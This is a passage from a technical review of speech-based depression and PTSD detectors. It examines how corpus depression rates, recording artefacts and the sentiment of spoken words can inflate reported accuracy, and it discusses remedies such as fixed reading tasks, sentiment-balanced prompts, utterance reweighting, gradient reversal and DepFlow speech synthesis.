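| ANDROIDS | Italian, reading a passage | 112 | 58 (52%) |
| DAIC-WOZ | English, interview | 141 | 41 (29%) |
| EATD | Chinese, set prompts | 162 | 30 (19%) |
| MPDD-Elderly | Chinese, interview | 87 | 11 (13%) |
| MPDD-Young | Chinese, reading and introduction | 88 | 10 (11%) |

Suppose a program uses no speech and scores each person by the share of depressed people in their corpus. Pairing each of the 150 depressed people with each of the 440 others gives 66,000 pairs. In 39,592 of them, the depressed person gets the higher score because their corpus has the higher rate of depression. In another 12,808, both people come from the same corpus and tie, which counts as half. The AUC is (39,592 + 6,404) / 66,000, or 0.697.

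Simple classifiers identified which corpus a recording came from with 97.5% to 99.8% accuracy, using each of six types of audio features. When Polak and colleagues trained depression detectors on the combined corpora, with no speaker in both the training and test sets, the AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.73. When they held out a whole corpus for testing, the AUCs fell to between 0.43 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Features from the XLS-R encoder scored highest on the combined data but lowest on unseen corpora.

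Differences in language, task and recording conditions could also explain that fall, so the researchers tested the effect of depression rates separately. They removed participants until every corpus had a rate of about 19%. For one version of WavLM, the gap between pooled and held-out AUCs shrank from 0.206 to 0.023. When they removed a similar number of people without changing the rates, the gap was 0.209.

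A second test found a smaller effect. The researchers shuffled the labels within each corpus, which removes any real link between speech and depression but keeps each corpus's depression rate the same. Pooled testing still had an average advantage of 0.060. Both tests indicate that models use these rates, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Some detectors still work on some new corpora. Ishikawa and Duke tested a published ANDROIDS system whose combined audio and text model had a macro-F1 of 0.955 on its own corpus. Its audio component reached an AUC of 0.77 on one Chinese corpus and 0.63 on another, but only 0.52 on E-DAIC and 0.48 on MODMA.

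Differences between corpora can make sentiment look more useful than it is. An interview about distress usually contains more negative words than a neutral reading passage, whoever is speaking. If the interview corpus also has a higher proportion of depressed speakers, sentiment will predict depression in the combined data even if it does not within either corpus. Researchers can separate the effect of sentiment from that of corpus by calculating the AUC within each corpus for both the detector and a sentiment-only baseline.

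### Recording cues and words in PTSD videos

The same problems appear in PTSD detection. In *Is It PTSD or the Production?*, Rizwan, Khan and Kamran (2026) examined a collection of 634 public videos, half of them showing people who had said publicly that they had PTSD. Most of the PTSD videos were veterans' testimonials or news clips, while most of the others were professionally produced celebrity interviews.

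A classifier that used only technical details of the video files, such as resolution and bitrate, had an AUC of 0.986. Another that used only the background, with the person removed, reached 0.945. Models that analysed faces scored between 0.93 and 0.96, so they had no clear advantage over the two classifiers that did not use the person's image.

The researchers then looked at 134 videos in which the technical details no longer predicted the label (AUC 0.505). A classifier trained on properties of the audio production, such as background noise and the number of speakers, scored 0.481. A model using only the interviewee's voice still reached 0.886, so those production cues could not explain its result.

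Spoken words might also be mistaken for mood in the voice. A classifier using only transcripts scored 0.923, and still scored 0.933 after the researchers deleted terms about diagnosis, trauma, treatment and the military. A model using only standard acoustic measures of the interviewee's voice scored 0.648. The full voice model also used features from a speech encoder, which can represent words. When the researchers statistically removed the part of the full voice model's scores that the transcript model could predict, the voice model's AUC fell from 0.886 to 0.662.

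That adjustment may remove some genuine vocal evidence, because people with more severe symptoms may both sound different and talk about different things. The remaining signal may also reflect differences other than mood, since veterans and celebrities could differ in age, sex and speaking style. The transcript result does not separate sentiment from topic. Distinguishing these explanations would require recordings from the same sources in which people with and without diagnosed PTSD talk about the same subjects.

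## When reliance on sentiment produces wrong results

A detector that relies on linguistic sentiment can be as accurate in use as it was in testing if negative words indicate depression equally well in both settings. It makes errors when that relationship changes. For example, a clinic may run a detector trained on interviews about sleep and mood on calls about a painful knee, where callers may use negative words to describe their pain even if they are not depressed.

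### How a changed link causes errors

Bayes' rule shows where the error enters:

odds of depression given the words = prior odds × P(words | depressed) / P(words | not depressed)

The prior odds of depression reflect how common it is among the people screened. When someone talks negatively, those odds should be multiplied by the rate of negative talk among depressed people divided by the rate among healthy people. A detector learns this ratio from its training recordings. If the two groups talk equally negatively in a new setting, the correct ratio is 1, but the detector still applies the old one.

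The earlier calculation from the DAIC-WOZ percentages indicates roughly how large the error is. It scored each remark by how much more common its sentiment was among depressed people, then added the scores of 86 remarks. The table converts those totals into probabilities of depression, assuming that 30% of the people screened are depressed. The last column allows for the similarity between one person's remarks, using the same illustrative correlation of 0.05. The last two mixes of remarks are invented.

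| Wording | Positive / neutral / negative | Probability, independent remarks | Probability, correlated remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the depressed group | 30.0 / 33.8 / 36.2% | 50% | 33% |
| Typical of the healthy group | 35.2 / 34.6 / 30.2% | 16% | 27% |
| Unhappy subject | 25 / 30 / 45% | 89% | 43% |
| Entirely neutral | 0 / 100 / 0% | 5% | 23% |

The detector estimates about a 50% probability of depression for a depressed person whose wording is typical of the depressed group. The estimate falls to about 16% if the same person uses the healthy group's typical wording, although only about five of the 86 remarks change from negative to positive. If the detector accounts for the correlation between remarks, the drop is much smaller, from 33% to 27%.

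Vocal evidence could in principle make up the difference, but if the remarks are independent, it would have to be about 5.3 times as likely in a depressed person as in a healthy one. A normally distributed vocal cue with an AUC of 0.65, about what Polle and colleagues found for Japanese speakers, gives a typical depressed speaker a likelihood ratio of only about 1.16, which would raise the 16% to 18%.

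Even if the link between sentiment and depression stays the same, some people will be misjudged. Yeh and colleagues measured a difference in negative emotion words between depressed and healthy participants in DAIC-WOZ (d = 0.49). This implies that about 31% of depressed participants use fewer of these words than the average healthy participant, and the same share of healthy participants use more than the average depressed participant. An ordinary test already counts these errors, but it could not have measured the ones added when the link changes.

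### Complaints, scripts, languages and chosen words

People who are grieving or making a complaint say negative things whether or not they are depressed. In the table, someone whose remarks are 45% negative gets a probability of 43% or 89%. So far, the evidence of such false alarms is mostly individual cases, such as the text-based overestimates of distress in the *CBT-Audio* therapy recordings. Grief can also change how someone sounds, so a detector that didn't use the words might still make the same mistake.

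A detector can still rely on words when people talk about neutral topics. The Kintsugi speakers discussed neutral topics, yet the transcript-only model of Abramenko and colleagues had a sensitivity and specificity of 68.3%, compared with 71% for their best model. Sentiment may explain only part of the transcript model's result, since a description of a holiday can also reveal someone's age or circumstances. Neutral topics may also hide some signs of depression. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* describes a study of 118 people in which those with higher depression scores used more words in positive and negative stories, but not in neutral ones.

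A shared script can shift everyone's scores, as the *Frankenstein* passage might have done. In the simple model, an entirely neutral script lowers everyone's probability of depression to 5% or 23%, so a fixed threshold of 30% would classify every reader as not depressed, including those who are.

The link between sentiment and depression may also differ between languages and cultures. Where people seldom mention distress to strangers, a depressed person's words will probably resemble everyone else's. The link could also reverse, as it seemed to in the small sample of Chinese psychiatric consultations. A detector that understood Chinese but had learned the English pattern would then adjust its scores in the wrong direction.

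Some people have reasons to influence the result. A person who fears losing a job could talk about pleasant things, and a person who wants treatment could dwell on unpleasant ones. Under the simple model, a few remarks might be enough, but this is a prediction, and only people who know that software is analysing them could try it.

### What masked depression means

Writers use "masked depression" to mean different things. *Camouflaging Depression* (Brown, 2025) studied the effort depressed people make to appear well. *Understanding masked depression* (Shetty et al., 2018) used the term for depression that shows mainly through bodily symptoms, which doctors may mistake for physical illness. *Smiling depression* (Bhattacharya, 2019) treats "smiling" and "masked" depression as the same condition, while the Mental Health Commission of Canada calls "smiling depression" a colloquial term.

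The definition of masked depression affects which error to expect. Shetty and colleagues surveyed 300 doctors in India by telephone, half of them psychiatrists. Among the other doctors, 44% had noticed chronic pain in most of their patients with masked depression, compared with 20% of the psychiatrists. Patients who describe chronic pain use negative language, so a detector that relied on sentiment might flag them, though for the wrong reason. It is more likely to miss a depressed person who says everything is fine.

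Many people describe masking their depression. Participants with bipolar disorder in *On being and having* spoke of "putting on a happy face" during depressive phases, and one said their mother did not believe the diagnosis as a result. *#MyDepressionLooksLike* found 236 tweets about hiding depression, some of which mentioned smiling, laughing and joking. These accounts show that people mask depression, but not how many do.

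Brown developed a 14-item questionnaire on camouflaging and gave it to 292 people with varying levels of depression. Camouflaging was common, and occurred to a similar degree across levels of depression and demographic groups. Scores were nevertheless associated with measures of depression, distress, fatigue and internalised stigma. The questionnaire measures the effort people put into camouflaging, which may or may not make their words more positive. There is still no good estimate of how many depressed people seem well in a transcript.

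Masking can also make the diagnostic labels wrong. *High-functioning depression* argues that the PHQ-9 may fail to capture persistent symptoms in people who minimise their distress. If such a person scores below the cutoff, a detector trained on their speech learns to treat it as healthy. If the detector then misses the depression of a similar person during testing, the error is scored as a correct result. Questionnaires can therefore correctly label people who mask only in conversation, but they will mislabel those who also mask on the form.

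### Whether the voice still shows depression

Proposals to make detectors ignore sentiment assume that depression is audible in a person's voice even when their words don't reveal it. Li and colleagues build this assumption into their description of camouflaged depression, which is positive or neutral language combined with depressive vocal patterns. The works they cite on camouflaged depression include Brown, who used questionnaires, and Shetty and colleagues, who interviewed doctors, but neither provides evidence about patients' voices. Li and colleagues tested their method on the standard DAIC-WOZ test set, which does not identify people who mask their depression.

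There appears to be no published test of a depression detector on people known to be masking their depression.

Some indirect evidence supports the assumption. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* cites an experiment in which detection was most accurate (87.5%) on positive tasks. The proposed explanation was that patients' voices lacked the buoyancy that normally comes with joy. Gerczuk and colleagues could also predict a small part of the changes in people's mood from recordings of positive thoughts. However, researchers had asked participants in both studies for positive speech. This is different from hiding an illness, because a person who laughs and jokes to seem well is changing their voice as well as their words.

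Sha and colleagues found evidence against the assumption in Bridge2AI, a collection of recordings from North American specialty clinics. They studied about 770 people, 100 of whom scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Everyone read the same passage about rainbows, so word choice could not help the classifiers. The researchers measured performance with Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. Their best classifier averaged 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across 50 random splits. None of the 11 acoustic measures, including pitch variability and speaking rate, correlated with depression more strongly than 0.08.

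This result casts doubt on simple acoustic measures more than on the voice in general. Sha and colleagues did not use a speech encoder, whereas Polle and colleagues found a modest signal in read speech with one, WavLM. The clinics also recruited people with voice and neurological disorders, which could obscure the effects of depression. The restricted timing of reading is a less likely explanation, because a story-retelling task gave essentially the same results.

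Researchers could use Brown's questionnaire to test directly whether a detector misses depression more often in people who camouflage it. They could record ordinary conversations of people whom clinicians have diagnosed with depression, then compare how often the detector misses those with high and low camouflaging scores. They would need to match the groups for severity and check the transcripts to see whose words were neutral or cheerful.

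### The nearest experiment

The closest substitute comes from general emotion recognition. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) introduces CREMA-ASIS, a set of 77,559 synthetic clips in which the emotion of the voice and the sentiment of the words vary separately. One combination, a sad voice with positive words, represents people who hide distress behind remarks such as "I am fine".

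The sentences came from Reddit comments that people had already labelled by emotion. Gratitude, admiration and approval counted as positive, while annoyance, disapproval and disappointment counted as negative. A speech synthesiser read the sentences aloud, copying the voice and tone of 91 actors. An emotion classifier removed clips that clearly had the wrong tone.

Chen and colleagues asked four audio-language models to name both the emotion of the voice and the sentiment of the words in 5,879 test clips. The table gives the share of clips for which a model got both right, before any fine-tuning on this data.

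| Voice | Words | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | GPT-audio-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | Positive | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Sad | Neutral | 0% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Sad | Negative | 17% | 30% | 16% | 12% |
| Happy | Negative | 0% | 1% | 13% | 0% |
| Happy | Positive | 16% | 10% | 70% | 52% |
| Neutral | Negative | 2% | 65% | 56% | 31% |

The models were poor at recognising sad voices even when the words were negative, but they did far worse when the words were positive or neutral. They also misidentified the emotion in most clips that paired a happy voice with negative words, as in a good-humoured complaint. Across all the clips, they identified the sentiment of the words 67% to 78% of the time and the emotion of the voice 17% to 43% of the time. GPT-audio-mini's figures are too low because they include 928 clips it failed to process as errors.

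The clips contained usable vocal emotion. When three listeners judged 150 of them, the majority answer matched the intended emotion 64.6% of the time. Two of the listeners were co-authors of the paper, but they did not see the labels. The comparable scores for the models are the 17% to 43% they achieved on vocal emotion, not the figures in the table, which require two correct answers. Probes also identified the vocal emotion about 75% of the time from the audio encoder's features, and fine-tuning on the clips greatly improved the models' answers.

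None of these models was trained to detect depression, so the 2% does not estimate how often a depression detector would recognise a masked case. Chen and colleagues expect real speech to be harder because acted sadness is usually more obvious than everyday emotion. However, synthetic speech may contain artefacts that confuse a model, and a detector trained on clinical recordings might pick up vocal signs that a general model misses.

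### Who bears the errors

There is no documented case, in the deployments described here, of someone being harmed because a voice detector relied on sentiment. But companies have deployed mental health software in settings where the link between words and depression could differ from that in the training data, sometimes without independent evidence that the software helped.

Kintsugi is the best-documented example. Medtech Insight's *Kintsugi's AI Software Analyzes Voice For Signs Of Depression, Anxiety* reported that call centres, telehealth services and remote monitoring apps had integrated its software for evaluation. Founder Grace Chang's slides *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, published by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, described the software as running in the background of telehealth visits and care-management calls, "invisible to the patient". But the people in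 Abramenko and colleagues' training data had talked about neutral subjects. Patients on care-management calls are likely to talk about illness, so a model that used their words could wrongly classify a patient without depression as depressed.

In Kintsugi's clinical testing, the audio used to measure accuracy came from the same psychiatric interview that provided the diagnosis, according to Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study*, a trial registration. Depressed patients describe their symptoms in such an interview, so a detector that used their words could do better in the trial than on an ordinary call.

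The company's statements about language also conflict. Chang's slides describe the product as "language-agnostic", but *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, the documentation for the model Kintsugi later released, limits it to English and warns of possible language and accent bias. The commercial product may have differed from the released model. The limit to English also does not prove that the model uses words, because pitch and rhythm vary between languages too.

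Errors would affect many people even without a change of setting. If a clinic screened 1,000 people, 100 of whom were depressed, with 71% sensitivity and specificity, it would miss 29 depressed people and wrongly flag 261 others. Sha and colleagues warn that unreliable screening can cause false reassurance and unnecessary referrals. If sentiment contributes to the errors, false reassurance will disproportionately affect depressed people who speak cheerfully, and unnecessary referrals will disproportionately affect people who talk about other troubles.

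Withholding uncertain results can make these errors harder to see. Chang's slides present a version that gives no clear result for 35% of people as a large improvement on current screening rates. The released software can also return an "indeterminate" result, and it excludes people who receive one from its sensitivity and specificity calculations. If many people who mask were excluded this way, the published accuracy would not show it.

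Kintsugi closed after failing to secure FDA clearance in time, Hart (2026) reported in The Verge article *It’s not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*. The slides list four meetings with the agency between 2022 and 2025, about topics such as trial design and accuracy. They don't mention a ruling on whether the software relied on words. The company announced in Chang's *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter* that it was making its core work open source. Anyone can now run the model, but the documentation advises against using it for diagnosis without clinical oversight.

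Other companies give patients more notice. Canary Speech tells clinicians to obtain informed consent and record at least 40 seconds of conversation for its depression and anxiety assessment. Asking for consent lets patients refuse, but it also lets those who want to influence the result choose their words.

Clarigent Health's Clairity app, which used a talking owl to transcribe and analyse counselling sessions, assessed children's suicide risk in more than 80 Cincinnati schools. The Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* (2025) reported that none of the schools had data showing that the app prevented suicides. The county's juvenile court used it for two years before dropping it over technical problems. Some researchers questioned its accuracy for young people of colour because Clarigent had trained it on the language of a mostly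 white population. Clairity openly analysed transcripts, so it was not a case of a hidden sentiment shortcut, but the same concern about accuracy applies to any voice detector that has learned from words.

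## Collecting and weighting recordings so that sentiment does not predict the label

Training does not reward a detector for linking negative words with depression if the two are uncorrelated in its training recordings. Researchers can prevent the correlation by controlling what participants talk about, or weaken it afterwards by giving some recordings more weight in training. Several corpora already include controlled speaking tasks, though usually for other reasons. No published study appears to have balanced clinical speech by sentiment.

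### Having everyone read the same text

When every speaker reads the same passage, a classifier cannot use their choice of words to predict the label. Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli (2023), in *The Androids Corpus*, recorded 118 speakers, of whom 110 both read a passage and gave an interview, so their read speech can be compared with ordinary talk. The passage was Aesop's fable of the north wind and the sun, and the interview questions were about everyday life, such as what the speakers did last weekend. Psychiatrists had diagnosed 64 of the 118 speakers with depression, and the other 54 were similar in age, sex and education.

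The researchers trained two detectors on each task and tested them on new speakers. Both used 32 acoustic measures, such as loudness and pitch. One averaged the measures over the whole recording, while the other, a small recurrent network, classified stretches of just over a second and took a majority vote.

| Detector | Reading: accuracy | Reading: F1 | Interview: accuracy | Interview: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
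| Averaged measures | 69.6% | 68.4% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| Recurrent network | 84.4% | 83.7% | 83.9% | 84.7% |

The network did as well on the fable as on the interview, even though each person provided about 50 seconds of reading, compared with 190 seconds of interview speech. The simpler detector did slightly better on the interview, but the difference was smaller than the variation in its accuracy between test groups.

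Pace may have helped in detecting depression from the read speech. Depressed participants took 52.9 seconds on average to do the reading, and the others took 47.4. Given the spread within each group, reading time alone would have an AUC of about 0.65. The patients were in treatment when they were recorded, so medication could account for some of the slowness.

Other results from read speech are weaker. Polle and colleagues found a modest signal in Japanese readers, and Sha and colleagues found almost none. The high scores in ANDROIDS could partly reflect some other difference between the patients and the comparison group, whom the researchers recruited by word of mouth.

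Reading aloud also leaves less room for the pauses of spontaneous speech, and a fable rarely evokes strong feelings. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Speech-based Clinical Depression Screening*, found that detection in a Chinese clinical sample worked about as well on chatbot conversations as on psychiatric interviews, and less well on reading. But people in conversation choose their own words, pause more and express more feeling, so any of these differences could explain the better results.

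Some developers leave out the reading task. *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* (2026) used only the ANDROIDS interviews because spontaneous speech is closer to real use. That is a fair reason, but leaving out the reading task removes the only part of the corpus in which the words can't help a model predict the label.

### Asking everyone for happy, neutral and unhappy speech

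A compromise is to let people choose their own words but ask everyone for the same mix of sentiments. In the Chinese corpus EATD, 162 student volunteers each answered three questions from a virtual interviewer in an app. The corpus documentation, *ICASSP2022 Depression*, lists one positive, one neutral and one negative recording for each volunteer.

The Mandarin corpus MODMA uses a longer version of this design. *A multi-modal open dataset for mental-disorder analysis* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants answered 18 interview questions, with the order of the moods (positive, neutral and negative) randomised. They were asked, for example, about the best gift they had ever received, to describe a friend, and what makes them desperate. They also described pictures and read aloud the fable "The North Wind and the Sun" and three lists of positive, neutral and negative words.

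The word lists would be useful for testing a trained detector. Everyone reads the same words, so the words cannot predict a speaker's group, but sentiment varies between lists. If a detector gave the same person a higher depression score for reading "wail" than for reading "happy", it would be responding to either the words or their effect on the voice.

Balanced prompts give everyone the same topics, but people can still respond differently. Shen, Yang and Lin (2022), in *Automatic Depression Detection*, trained classifiers on the EATD recordings and transcripts. Their best text model had an F1 score of 0.65 and their best audio model 0.66, while labelling everyone as depressed would score 0.31. Yeh and colleagues found almost no difference in negative emotion words between depressed and non-depressed volunteers in this corpus, so the text model may have used other aspects of the answers.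 The corpus has only 30 depressed volunteers, so neither result is precise.

In *Interpretable Topic Modeling of Spontaneous Speech in Depression Using Large Language Models*, Cortal, Guessoum and colleagues (2026) used a language model to group transcripts by meaning, without showing it any diagnoses, and then checked whether depressed people were concentrated in certain groups. For answers to MODMA's neutral questions, the association between group and diagnosis (Cramér's V) was 0.55, compared with the roughly 0.25 that unrelated groups would typically give in so small a sample. In one group, people dwelt on poor health, anxiety and lost motivation. In the ANDROIDS interviews, the association was 0.74, even though the questions were about everyday life.

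Cortal and colleagues also studied 1,338 people from the general French population. When participants described their current feelings and sleep, the topic groups accounted for 19% of the variation in depression scores. When they described a positive or negative event, either past or expected, the figure was 5% or less. Asking everyone to describe a given kind of event therefore seems to limit how much the topic reveals about depression, although the analysis did not measure sentiment separately.

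A Mandarin study with 310 depressed and 226 healthy speakers shows how a badly chosen "neutral" prompt can undo the balance. In *Ensemble learning with speaker embeddings in multiple speech task stimuli*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) sorted the interview questions into positive, neutral and negative using ratings from 33 volunteers. They concluded that neutral prompts worked best for detection. The table shows the accuracy for each prompt, averaged over their nine sets of audio features, using the better of the two types of classifier.

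| Prompt | Assigned mood | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Describe your holiday plans | Positive | 61.8% |
| Share a good memory | Positive | 61.8% |
| How are you feeling these days? | Neutral | 65.6% |
| How is your health these days? | Neutral | 71.3% |
| How do you rate yourself? | Neutral | 62.4% |
| Describe a very painful event | Negative | 60.8% |
| Describe a happy face | Positive | 61.8% |
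| Describe a calm face | Neutral | 60.9% |
| Describe a sad face | Negative | 61.8% |

Labelling everyone as depressed would be right 57.8% of the time, so most of the prompts gave only a small improvement. The neutral prompts did better because of the questions about health and feelings, which depressed people may answer by describing their symptoms. Liu and colleagues used speaker-recognition features, which can also capture some of what is said. The words may therefore have contributed, but people may also sound different when they talk about being ill.

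Researchers building a corpus to limit the sentiment shortcut should check the sentiment of the answers as well as the questions. This requires tagging the transcripts and reporting how sentiment differs between the groups for each prompt.

### Does emotional intensity matter more than mood?

If both pleasant and unpleasant emotional topics help detection, researchers could collect more cheerful speech from depressed people without losing accuracy. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* argues this using MODMA. Each of its three detectors used the fable and six interview answers of one mood from each of the 52 speakers. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation with different people in the training and test sets, and repeated it 50 times with new random starting weights. The table gives averages and standard deviations over those runs.

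| Speech | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable and positive answers | 83.8% (2.6) | 84.4% (2.5) |
| Fable and neutral answers | 81.5% (2.1) | 82.1% (2.6) |
| Fable and negative answers | 84.0% (2.1) | 85.0% (2.2) |

Both emotional conditions beat the neutral one (p < 0.001) and did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers conclude that arousal matters more than valence for detection.

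The design does not support that conclusion, because the study did not measure arousal. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the positive and negative questions raised arousal and the neutral ones did not. Pleasant topics could also help for a different reason than unpleasant ones. For instance, depressed people might sound less joyful than others when describing a gift, and pause more when describing despair.

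The p-values are misleading too. All 50 runs use the same 52 people, so they show how much the result depends on the starting weights, not whether it would hold for other speakers. More runs would lower the p-values without adding any participants. The largest gap in accuracy, 2.5 percentage points, is about one person out of 52. An accuracy of 84% from 52 people has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points.

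The study also gives no results for the fable alone, so the contribution of the interview answers is unknown. Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in ten times as many speakers, but their neutral questions asked about symptoms, so their comparison is confounded too. A better experiment would have listeners rate each answer for valence and arousal, then compare calm and excited speech about equally pleasant things.

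Vocal differences between depressed and healthy people do not seem to depend on one kind of task. *Acoustic differences between healthy and depressed people* (2019) compared voices across 12 speaking situations and found that one measure of the sound spectrum differed significantly between the groups in each of four tasks. Such measures are good candidates for a detector that has to work whatever people are talking about, provided that differences in recording conditions do not explain the group differences.

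### Reweighting recordings that already exist

Nobody can go back and ask the DAIC-WOZ participants for happier stories, but developers can change how much each utterance counts during training. The weight for an utterance with sentiment s from a person with label y is

w(s,y) = P(s)P(y) / P(s,y)

P(s) is the share of all utterances with that sentiment, P(y) is the share from people with that label, and P(s,y) is the share with both. The numerator is how common the combination would be if sentiment and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is.

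Suppose 30% of the utterances come from depressed speakers. With the percentages that Li and colleagues measured, the calculation for negative utterances goes as follows:

1. Negative utterances make up 0.30 × 36.2% + 0.70 × 30.2%, or 32.0%, of the total.
2. If sentiment and label were unrelated, 0.320 × 0.30, or 9.6%, of all utterances would be both negative and from depressed speakers.
3. The actual share is 0.362 × 0.30, or 10.9%.
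4. The weight is 9.6 / 10.9, or about 0.88.

The same steps give the other five weights.

| Sentiment | Depressed speaker | Healthy speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Neutral | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Negative | 0.88 | 1.06 |

During training, the developer multiplies the penalty for each error by the utterance's weight. Misclassifying a depressed person's cheerful remark then carries a larger penalty than misclassifying the same person's gloomy one. With these weights, negative remarks make up 32.0% of the total weight in each group, so knowing that a remark is negative no longer helps to predict its label.

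Weighting usually reduces a dataset's effective size, because some examples get little weight. The effective number of utterances is (Σw)² / Σw², which here is about 9,200 out of 9,234. The loss is tiny because sentiment is only weakly related to diagnosis in any single utterance.

Balancing the two classes, which is common, does not stop sentiment from predicting the label. Li and colleagues trained on equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed examples, as did Shen and colleagues. That stops a model from favouring the larger group, but if the extra examples are copies chosen at random, the depressed group's utterances are still more often negative than the other group's.

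### Where weighting falls short

Errors in the sentiment tags make the weights less accurate. Suppose the software misclassifies one utterance in five at random, with the errors split evenly between the two wrong classes. The true gap in negative remarks would then be 8.6 percentage points, not the 6.0 in the audit, and weighting by the faulty tags would still leave a gap of about 4.4. Different taggers would also produce different weights. Li and colleagues used a large language model, whereas *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care* (Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues, 2026) scored sentiment with VADER, an older rule-based program.

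After weighting by three broad sentiment classes, a model can still use differences in wording within each class. Finer categories would account for more of these differences but leave fewer examples in each category. A combination of category and label that is ten times rarer than expected gets a weight of 10, so one unusual recording counts as ten.

Weighting also cannot supply kinds of speech that are missing from the recordings. DAIC-WOZ has plenty of positive remarks by depressed people, roughly 830 in the training set on the 30% assumption. But it may have few or no depressed participants who stay cheerful for a whole interview, as some people with masked depression do.

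Balancing sentiment across utterances does not guarantee that it is balanced across interviews. Suppose half of the depressed participants make only positive remarks and half make only negative ones, while every healthy participant makes an equal number of both. Each group's remarks are half positive and half negative, so every utterance gets a weight of 1. Yet a model that takes in a whole interview could identify every depressed person because their remarks are all positive or all negative. Weighting people by the sentiment of their whole interview would address this, but the training set has only 31 depressed people to divide among the sentiment categories.

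Weighting the recordings may have little effect on large networks. If a fine-tuned encoder can memorise the label of every training utterance, its training errors fall close to zero however they are weighted, leaving little error for the weights to scale. Stopping training early or using a smaller network should increase the weights' effect.

Weighting can also discard real vocal evidence. If depressed people sound most depressed when they talk about unhappy things, their negative remarks are the clearest examples of a depressed voice, and the weights make those remarks count less in training. On an ordinary test set, where sentiment still predicts the label, a successfully reweighted detector might well score lower than the original, so developers would need to test it within each sentiment class to see whether it had improved.

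In the nearest precedent, Polak and colleagues removed participants to equalise depression rates between corpora and greatly reduced a different shortcut. Li and colleagues, who identified the sentiment gap in DAIC-WOZ, generated synthetic speech but did not compare it with reweighting. It is therefore unknown whether reweighting, which requires far fewer resources, would have worked as well.

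## Training on speech whose words and voice disagree

Speech synthesis can add kinds of speech that nobody recorded, which reweighting cannot do. DepFlow, which Li and colleagues built after finding the sentiment gap in DAIC-WOZ, generates depressed-sounding voices saying positive or neutral things. Developers add this speech to a detector's training data so that cheerful words appear with the depressed label more often, which encourages the detector to learn from the voice.

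An experiment outside depression suggests that such data helps only if the words stop being an easy way to solve the task. Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, trained a model to match recordings with written captions. Adding a large amount of ordinary speech raised its accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13% to 89%, but its accuracy at recognising vocal emotion fell from 35% to 21%. Tonmoy then tried two sets of emotional recordings as a remedy:

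- In 7,442 clips, actors spoke twelve fixed sentences in different emotions. Training on these raised emotion accuracy to 51%.
- In 29,428 clips of everyday sound, every caption named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter. After the same number of passes through the data, emotion accuracy had changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

With the everyday clips, the model could match the caption "a man yelling, ducks nearby" to its recording using only the sound of the ducks. When Tonmoy simplified the captions so that they differed only in emotion, training on the same audio raised emotion accuracy by 8.9 points. A depression detector predicts a label instead of matching captions, but its training also favors whichever cue is easiest to use.

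### Removing information with gradient reversal

DepFlow needs a description of how depressed someone sounds that contains as little as possible about who they are and what they are saying. It gets this from gradient reversal, a method that trains a network to be good at one prediction and bad at another. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe the procedure, which for speech would work as follows:

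1. An encoder turns a recording into features.
2. One classifier uses the features to predict depression. A second classifier, the adversary, uses them to predict something unwanted, such as the speaker's identity.
3. Training adjusts both classifiers to reduce their errors.
4. Training also adjusts the encoder to reduce the errors in predicting depression. For the adversary, it reverses the direction of the adjustment, so the encoder changes in whatever way makes the speaker harder to identify.

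The encoder therefore minimises

L_depression − λ L_speaker

where each L is a classifier's prediction error and λ sets how strongly the encoder works against the adversary.

*A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement* (Ravi, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same problem, used this method to remove speaker identity from depression detectors. On the 35 DAIC-WOZ development participants, macro-F1 rose from 0.619 to 0.646 with spectrograms, from 0.646 to 0.660 with raw audio, and from 0.686 to 0.692 with wav2vec 2.0 features. The best values of λ on this corpus were small, between 0.000001 and 0.001, and the speakers remained almost as easy to tell apart. With spectrograms, a measure of how well the features separated speakers fell only from 4.81 to 4.60.

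An encoder may retain information that its adversary can't detect but another classifier can. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, which they inferred from dialect and location. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49%, no better than guessing. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on its features. This classifier identified race with 56% accuracy, and with 60% accuracy on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without adversarial training, the figure had been 64.5%.

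*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found the same problem outside speech. According to the paper, information about an unwanted attribute is especially likely to survive when the adversary is small or when the attribute is correlated with the one the network must predict. Sentiment is correlated with the depression label in DAIC-WOZ, so it should be among the harder attributes to remove.

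### How DepFlow produces a depressed voice

DepFlow has three parts: an encoder that describes how depressed a voice sounds, a speech synthesiser, and a way to choose the severity.

The encoder starts from WavLM features. It gives more weight to some frames of an utterance than others, calculates the weighted mean and standard deviation, and compresses the result into an embedding of 32 numbers. A classifier then uses this embedding to predict which of five PHQ-8 severity levels the speaker belongs to, by answering four yes-or-no questions about whether the level is above each boundary. For someone at the middle level, the correct answers are yes, yes, no and no. The prediction error is

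L_sup = −Σ [t_k log σ(o_k) + (1 − t_k) log(1 − σ(o_k))]

where t_k is 1 if the answer to question k is yes and 0 if it is no, and σ(o_k) is the probability that the classifier gives to yes.

Two adversaries work against this classifier. One tries to identify the speaker, and the other tries to identify a speech sound. The full training objective is

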